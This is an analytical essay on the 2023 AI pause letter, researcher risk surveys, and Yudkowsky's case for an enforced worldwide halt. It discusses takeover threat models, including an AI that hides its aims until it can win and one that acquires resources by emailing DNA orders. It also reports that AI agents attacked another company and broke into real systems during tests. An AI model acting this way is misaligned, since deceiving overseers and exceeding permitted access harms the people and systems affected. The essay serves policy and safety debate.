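| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 48% |
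| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 38% to 51%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 51% |

The last column is only a rough comparison because the 2022 figure comes from the question with five outcomes, while the 2024 figure combines three versions of the question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general version in 2023. That mean rose to 18.3% in 2024.

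The surveys' obvious weakness is their low response rates. If everyone who ignored the 2022 invitation would have answered below 10%, the true share of researchers giving at least 10% would be about 0.48 × 0.17, or 8%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all the surveys, argues that the bias is much smaller than this. The invitation did not mention risk, and in 2023 about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a strong reply to the charge that the result came from worried people being more likely to respond, but it doesn't make guesses about the distant future reliable.

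The 2024 edition helps explain the replies that Struckman and Kupiec received. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry mostly about deepfakes. Many signatories may have held similar views, but nobody seems to have asked them for a probability.

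Some researchers who saw a serious risk did not want a pause. In the 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic with faster AI progress over the next five years, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current pace.

These results may not apply to the signatories, because people who volunteer for a cause can hold very different views from others in their profession. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The audience answered a slightly different question more than two years later, but the organisers also attributed part of the gap to self-selection.

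### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune noted that the signatories included many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter. Bengio and Russell signed both. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said that many people shared the worry privately.

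The Statement on AI Risk explicitly mentions extinction, which FLI's letter only implied, but it does not give a cause or a probability. Someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI could sign it without fearing that anyone will lose control of a machine. A signatory could also reasonably call preventing extinction a global priority whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

A signature is weaker evidence of a belief when more people without that belief would also sign. Suppose that 20 of every 100 AI experts seriously fear extinction, and that 12 of those 20 would sign the pause letter. If 24 of the other 80 would also sign it because they worry about jobs or propaganda, only a third of its signatories fear extinction. If 12 of the experts who fear extinction and only 4 of the others would sign a sentence about extinction, three-quarters of its signatories fear extinction. These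 numbers are invented, but the replies to Struckman and Kupiec suggest that many people did sign the pause letter for reasons other than fear of extinction.

The extinction statement is weaker evidence than the pause letter of what its signatories were willing to do. It contained no specific policy demand, so a chief executive could sign it and carry on as before, perhaps while appearing responsible. The pause letter's demand would have placed a heavy burden on the leading labs, although it required no sacrifice from most academics who signed it.

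People who feared extinction from AI did not always support a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Altman as calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Amodei as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. Both signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter.

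## Why people who expected a sudden takeover wanted more

Like Altman and Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), feared a catastrophe but did not sign the pause letter. He explained in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023, as news of the letter was spreading, that he thought FLI had understated the danger and asked for too little. He respected the people who had signed and called a six-month moratorium "an improvement on the margin". But if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, he expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

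### Yudkowsky's premises

His case for a much longer halt has five premises:

1. The danger comes from AI that is smarter than people, not from AI that merely competes with them.
2. A lab could cross the critical line without noticing.
3. A superhuman system that did not care about people would kill everyone.
4. Nobody would get a second try.
5. Learning to build such a system safely could take thirty years or more.

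In his first premise, Yudkowsky corrects the letter for starting with "human-competitive intelligence". His argument depends on AI going well beyond human ability, not on how well GPT-4 really did on the bar exam. FLI's worries about jobs and propaganda do not require AI that capable.

He put the second premise cautiously, writing that it "currently seems imaginable" that a lab would cross the line without noticing. Nobody can calculate in advance which abilities will appear when, and OpenAI had admitted that it couldn't predict some of GPT-4's. This shows that testing might fail, but not that it probably would.

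The third premise combines two claims, that the system would not care about people and that it would win. Yudkowsky thought developers could in principle make an AI care about people, but that nobody yet knew how. He complained that OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out alignment and that DeepMind had no plan. An AI that lacked such care would not need to hate people or be conscious to harm them, because it would have other uses for the atoms they are made of.

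Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that humanity would lose a conflict with a superhuman AI. He compared it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player, and to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He also argued that an AI could act in the physical world by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, which would give it the parts for artificial life forms.

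In the chess comparison, Stockfish starts with as many pieces as the child, whereas people start with nearly all the factories, power stations and weapons. Even Stockfish would lose with only a king. A superhuman system would first have to acquire resources without people stopping it, and some laboratory would have to fill its orders. Great intelligence would make this easier, and companies already give AI agents money and computer access, but the analogy does not show that the system would succeed.

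Under the fourth premise, ordinary engineering would not be enough because engineers learn from failures such as collapsed bridges, and nobody would be left to learn from this one. Rosman had a similar but less certain worry about having only "one shot."

Yudkowsky supported the fifth premise with a rough comparison. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, so he thought making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long". By safe he meant only that it would not kill everyone. The comparison leaves out how many people do the work. Struckman and Kupiec cite an estimate, also from TIME, that only 80 to 120 researchers worldwide worked on alignment full-time. Thirty years of work by 100 people is 3,000 person-years, which 1,000 people could finish in three years if the work could be divided perfectly. Some discoveries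 have to wait for others, so it would take longer than that, but the number of researchers could still matter as much as the length of the pause.

### What he asked for

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He considered allowing AI trained only for biology, without text from the internet, but would have dropped this exception if it complicated matters. Governments would shut down large chip clusters, track every chip sold and cap training compute. They would lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient, which FLI's fixed line at GPT-4 did not account for.

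The most controversial part was enforcement. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs, and that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear war.

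He added two explanations within days. In the first, he argued that every law ultimately depends on force, and that he had been open about the harm his proposal could cause so that others could argue it was too great. In the second, he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that countries should be willing to destroy a data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that they should say so clearly in advance, since he thought unclear intentions had helped start both world wars. He accepted that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, but cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent for acting against countries that had not signed.

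Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt any of this. He wrote that he would back a six-month moratorium if it were part of a plan for humanity to survive, but that no such plan existed.

### Signatories who also wanted more

Some people with similar fears did sign. *Links For April 2023* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, names Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, among the signatories. Soares and Yudkowsky ran the same small institute and later wrote a book together, so their different decisions about the letter probably reflected tactics more than how dangerous they thought AI was.

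James Koppel, a signatory who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec, thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, so a six-month pause would not satisfy him. But he saw the letter as an attempt to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground", and he would do a lot to convince even one person to take the risk more seriously.

Koppel argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. This is a different argument from Yudkowsky's, because it doesn't require confidence that disaster will happen. Suppose that AI brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss L if it kills everyone. Building it is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below

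B ÷ (B + L)

If extinction is 99 times as bad as success is good, the limit is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is even worse would set a lower limit. But the formula compares building AI with never building it. A delay loses only part of B, and it reduces the risk only if people use the time to make AI safer.

Connor Leahy, the chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, also signed the letter, according to Fortune (2023). In a later essay, he and a co-author who signed as Gabe wrote that in a saner world "all AGI progress should have already stopped", and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. They criticised people who privately agreed but publicly asked for less, above all supporters of responsible scaling policies. The essay does not discuss the pause letter, but its criticism also seems to apply to anyone who signed the letter while wanting a complete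 stop, including Leahy, unless they said so openly.

### Whether the danger has to be sudden

Yudkowsky wrote that everyone would die "shortly" after somebody built a system that was too powerful, and he imagined minds working millions of times faster than people's. But his five premises don't cover how fast an AI would improve or how long a takeover would last.

Let w be the time between the first clear sign of danger and the moment when nobody can stop the system. Let r be the time people need to recognise the sign, agree on a response and carry it out. They lose control if

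w < r

A fast takeoff of the kind Bostrom described, lasting hours or days, would leave very little warning time. But warning can also be short if an AI improves over ten years and hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them. Even two years of warning would be too little if governments needed five years to agree on a treaty. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore follows even without a sudden jump, provided that an AI crosses an unseen threshold, gains decisive superiority and causes an irreversible result.

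Speed still affects how likely those conditions are. If AI improves slowly, developers can study many systems just below the dangerous level, so they are less likely to cross that level without noticing. Belrose, who opposed a pause, thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from fast takeoffs. She and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a dangerous system would reveal itself in time. Gradual progress makes people much safer if it would, but helps much less if the system would hide its aims.

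People can also prepare to respond faster. Miotti, who worked at Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI, proposed an emergency system with monitoring, an alarm and the power to halt AI development or withdraw a model. Regulators would hold regular drills and time how long they took to stop a training run. This would reduce the response time, r, but it would not help against a system that gave no sign of danger.

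### What six months would buy

If safety needs thirty years of work, a six-month pause provides one-sixtieth of that time. *Links For April 2023* reports that many people mocked the letter because nobody had an argument for why a six-month delay would help.

The delay has some value even on Yudkowsky's assumptions. Suppose that superhuman AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next forty years, that safe methods will be ready in exactly thirty, and that everyone dies if the AI comes first. A six-month pause saves humanity only if the AI would otherwise have arrived in the last six months before the methods were ready. The chance of that is 0.5 ÷ 40, or 1.25%. With eight billion people alive, the pause would save 100 million lives on average, a large benefit for a short delay. But the chance of everyone dying falls only from 75% to about 74%. Yudkowsky could therefore consistently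 call the moratorium an improvement and still think the letter gave people a false idea of what was needed.

A six-month pause is much more useful if developers learn from each generation of models how to correct the next. Suppose it takes a year to find and repair the serious faults in a model, but labs start training its successor after six months. A six-month pause would let them finish the repairs first. They would run short of time again with the following model unless they slowed down permanently or learned to repair faults faster, so a gradualist might want a pause before every generation. Each pause would let labs finish useful work, whereas on Yudkowsky's view nearly all of the work would remain after six months.

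### From belief to policy

The table shows how differences in belief lead to different requests.

| Belief | Request | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger grows in steps, and people can correct mistakes | A pause of at least six months, then audited development | The pause letter |
| Tests will show when a model becomes dangerous | Keep building, and add safeguards or stop when tests require it | Supporters of responsible scaling policies |
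| Even a 1% chance of extinction is too high | Nothing more powerful than GPT-4 | Koppel |
| The chance that everyone dies is above 10% | An immediate stop to all progress towards AGI | Leahy and Gabe |
| Companies cannot control advanced AI, but one secure institution might learn how | A worldwide compute cap for everyone else | Miotti |
| Superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, with no second try | An indefinite worldwide halt, enforced by airstrikes if necessary | Yudkowsky |

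People's estimates of the probability of disaster only partly explain why some wanted more than a six-month pause. Leahy and Gabe gave a figure that many ordinary AI researchers shared, and Koppel's argument requires only a 1% chance of disaster, yet all three wanted to stop immediately. Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25% and kept building. Whether people think they can correct mistakes and whether they think others would also stop seem to matter at least as much.

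### Whether a small request leads to larger ones

Many people who wanted a long halt defended the letter as a first step, reasoning that a longer pause would look less extreme once labs had paused for six months without ruining themselves. One participant in a later online debate about pausing called the six-month request "really just a foot-in-the-door".

The Future of Life Institute's later campaigns give this some support. By August 2026 the pause letter had 31,810 signatures on the institute's website. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for much more, a prohibition with no end date, and had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many. AI had also improved enormously between the two, so the pause letter may have had little to do with the statement's greater support.

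People inside the companies asked for less. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that he had talked to many of the lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, more than three years after the letter, and that "they don't want a pause". Some of the employees were worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand.

A small request can also get in the way of a larger one. Leahy and Gabe reported that people often told them they were a minority even among those who worked on AI safety, because so many others publicly supported responsible scaling. They wrote that Amodei had used such policies to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. They called it lying to hide a belief in a full stop in a way that predictably misleads others.

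That goes too far, as a reader of their essay pointed out. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided she does not deny wanting $20. Koppel met this condition, since he told two interviewers exactly what he thought. Others replied that the radicals might help the moderates, because a demand to stop everything makes a six-month pause look reasonable.

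The letter proposed that labs use the pause to write protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and then carry on. If the labs had written them and announced that they were ready to continue, a signatory who thought no such protocols could exist yet would have had to object, and the labs could fairly have asked why she had signed. One forum commenter declined to sign for this reason. The objection does not apply to Koppel's aim of attracting attention, but it is a good reason for someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs not to endorse the whole plan.

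### Whether such confidence is justified

Yudkowsky wrote that disaster was "the obvious thing that would happen" if superhuman AI were built under something like present conditions. Few AI researchers were so sure. In AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. Respondents were considering all future AI, including systems that developers had built with great care, so their estimate is not directly comparable with his view. But the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

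An unusual view can be right, but holding one is a reason for caution before acting on it. If every confident minority took drastic action, the world would suffer many disasters that most experts had warned against. Yudkowsky wanted governments to act and was not proposing to act alone, and governments would hear from other experts first.

Another objection was that alignment was keeping pace with capabilities, contrary to Yudkowsky's claim. If it were falling behind, GPT-4 should have been harder to align than GPT-3, but OpenAI reported that GPT-4 behaved better. Yudkowsky's supporters replied that a system might behave well only while it was too weak to gain from behaving badly. This reply is consistent with his premises but makes them hard to test, because bad behaviour would confirm them and good behaviour would count for little against them. A sceptic can reasonably ask what evidence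 would make Yudkowsky less worried. The best evidence would come from a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings, which nobody had in 2023.

### Whether enforcement could cause a war

The demand for airstrikes drew the strongest reaction. One commenter, though "genuinely frightened of AGI", called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance of doom below 20%, because bombing Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war.

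This depends on more than the chance of doom. Let d be the chance that AI kills everyone without a halt, and f the share of that risk that an enforced halt would remove. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill a quarter of humanity. The halt then saves more lives than it costs, on average, as long as it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than

4 × f × d

| Chance of doom without a halt (d) | Halt removes 10% of the risk | Halt removes 90% of the risk |
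|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 18% |
| 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 99% | 40% | Any increase |

Someone with a fairly ordinary estimate of the chance of doom could therefore accept a considerable risk of war if the halt were sure to work. But a halt that started a war between great powers might well fail, since the surviving governments could hide their data centres and build AI for their armies. The people who called the plan insane were probably right if they expected this. The formula also counts only deaths, so it leaves out, among other things, the generations who would never be born after an extinction.

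Yudkowsky's defenders replied that being willing to use force does not mean having to, since diplomacy and sanctions would come first and a small country would probably give in once the great powers had agreed. They also noted that neither the Osirak strike nor Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected reactor in Syria led to a full-scale war. Another commenter pointed out that Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, was attacking countries that had none, so neither case shows how China or Russia would respond.

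The plan is therefore much more plausible as a treaty that the United States and China both want, with force threatened against small countries and rogue groups, than as something one of them imposes on the other. Yudkowsky hoped for such a treaty. He insisted that China must see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and that humanity would "live or die as one". But he did not exempt a great power that refused to join. In his second explanation, he imagined Russia staying outside an alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom and China, and argued that the allies should be willing to destroy a large Russian data centre even if Russia was certain to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The same reasoning would apply if China refused, which is when the plan would be most likely to cause the war its critics feared.

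### Whether warnings will come first

People who expect gradual progress can reply that a full halt is unnecessary now, because less dangerous failures will come first and persuade governments to act. Phillip Isola, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, described a common "pragmatic perspective that you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". Yudkowsky's fourth premise rules this out if the first catastrophe leaves no chance to regulate afterward.

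By late 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. These warnings count against any version of the sudden-takeover story in which everything looks fine until the final day. They count less against Yudkowsky's own premises, which allow for weaker systems that misbehave. He claimed only that people might not recognise the critical line, and a system that attacks another company to pass a test differs from one that hides its aims until it can win.

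Gradualists have a harder time explaining how labs responded to the warnings. Labs halted some training for between 11 days and several weeks, repaired the faults they had found and continued. This was sensible if the faults were the kind that repairs can fix. But if they were early signs of the danger Yudkowsky described, the labs saw them and continued anyway, so r may be very large even when the signs are clear.

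### The 2025 book and the treaty proposals

MIRI had long worked mainly on technical alignment. When people hoped that policy would solve the problem, Yudkowsky used to tell them to try banning gain-of-function research first, as an easier test. The TIME article was an early sign that the institute was changing direction. In January 2024, its new chief executive wrote that policy work offered "a glimmer of hope". Yudkowsky denied that he had become optimistic about policy and wrote that "there is just nothing else left".

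In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title repeats the main claim of the TIME article almost word for word, but the book relies less on any particular story of a takeover. It argues that people can sometimes predict how something will end without predicting how it will get there, just as anyone can tell that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. The book includes one detailed takeover story, but as an illustration rather than a forecast. Suddenness is therefore even less important to the case than it was in 2023.

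Researchers at MIRI also drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The thresholds in these requests changed more than their duration did.

| Proposal | Threshold | Duration |
|---|---|---|
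| Pause letter, 2023 | Nothing more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| TIME article, 2023 | A compute ceiling that falls over time; no figure | Indefinite |
| Miotti's paper for the 2023 AI summit | 10^24 FLOP, except in one international institution | Until there is compelling evidence of safety |
| The book, 2025 | International monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 | No end date |
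| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | A ban above 10^24 FLOP; monitoring from 10^22 | Until superintelligence can be developed safely |

The book's limit applies to owning chips, so inspectors would not have to know what anyone was training. It is also very low. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, eight of them would need about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a low figure because nobody knows where the danger begins, which is the second premise of the TIME article. They also wanted to ban the publication of research into more efficient AI, because such research would make the limit less effective. They thought governments should be prepared to destroy an illegal data centre by force if everything else failed.

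The treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP is about one twenty-first of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Miotti had proposed the same figure two years earlier, although he thought existing frontier systems were not yet powerful enough to cause extinction. In 2023 this cap would have been far stricter than FLI's line, stopping labs well short of another GPT-4. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by late 2025. The treaty would then have allowed almost the same capability as the pause letter, and would have differed mainly in how long the limit lasted and who enforced it.
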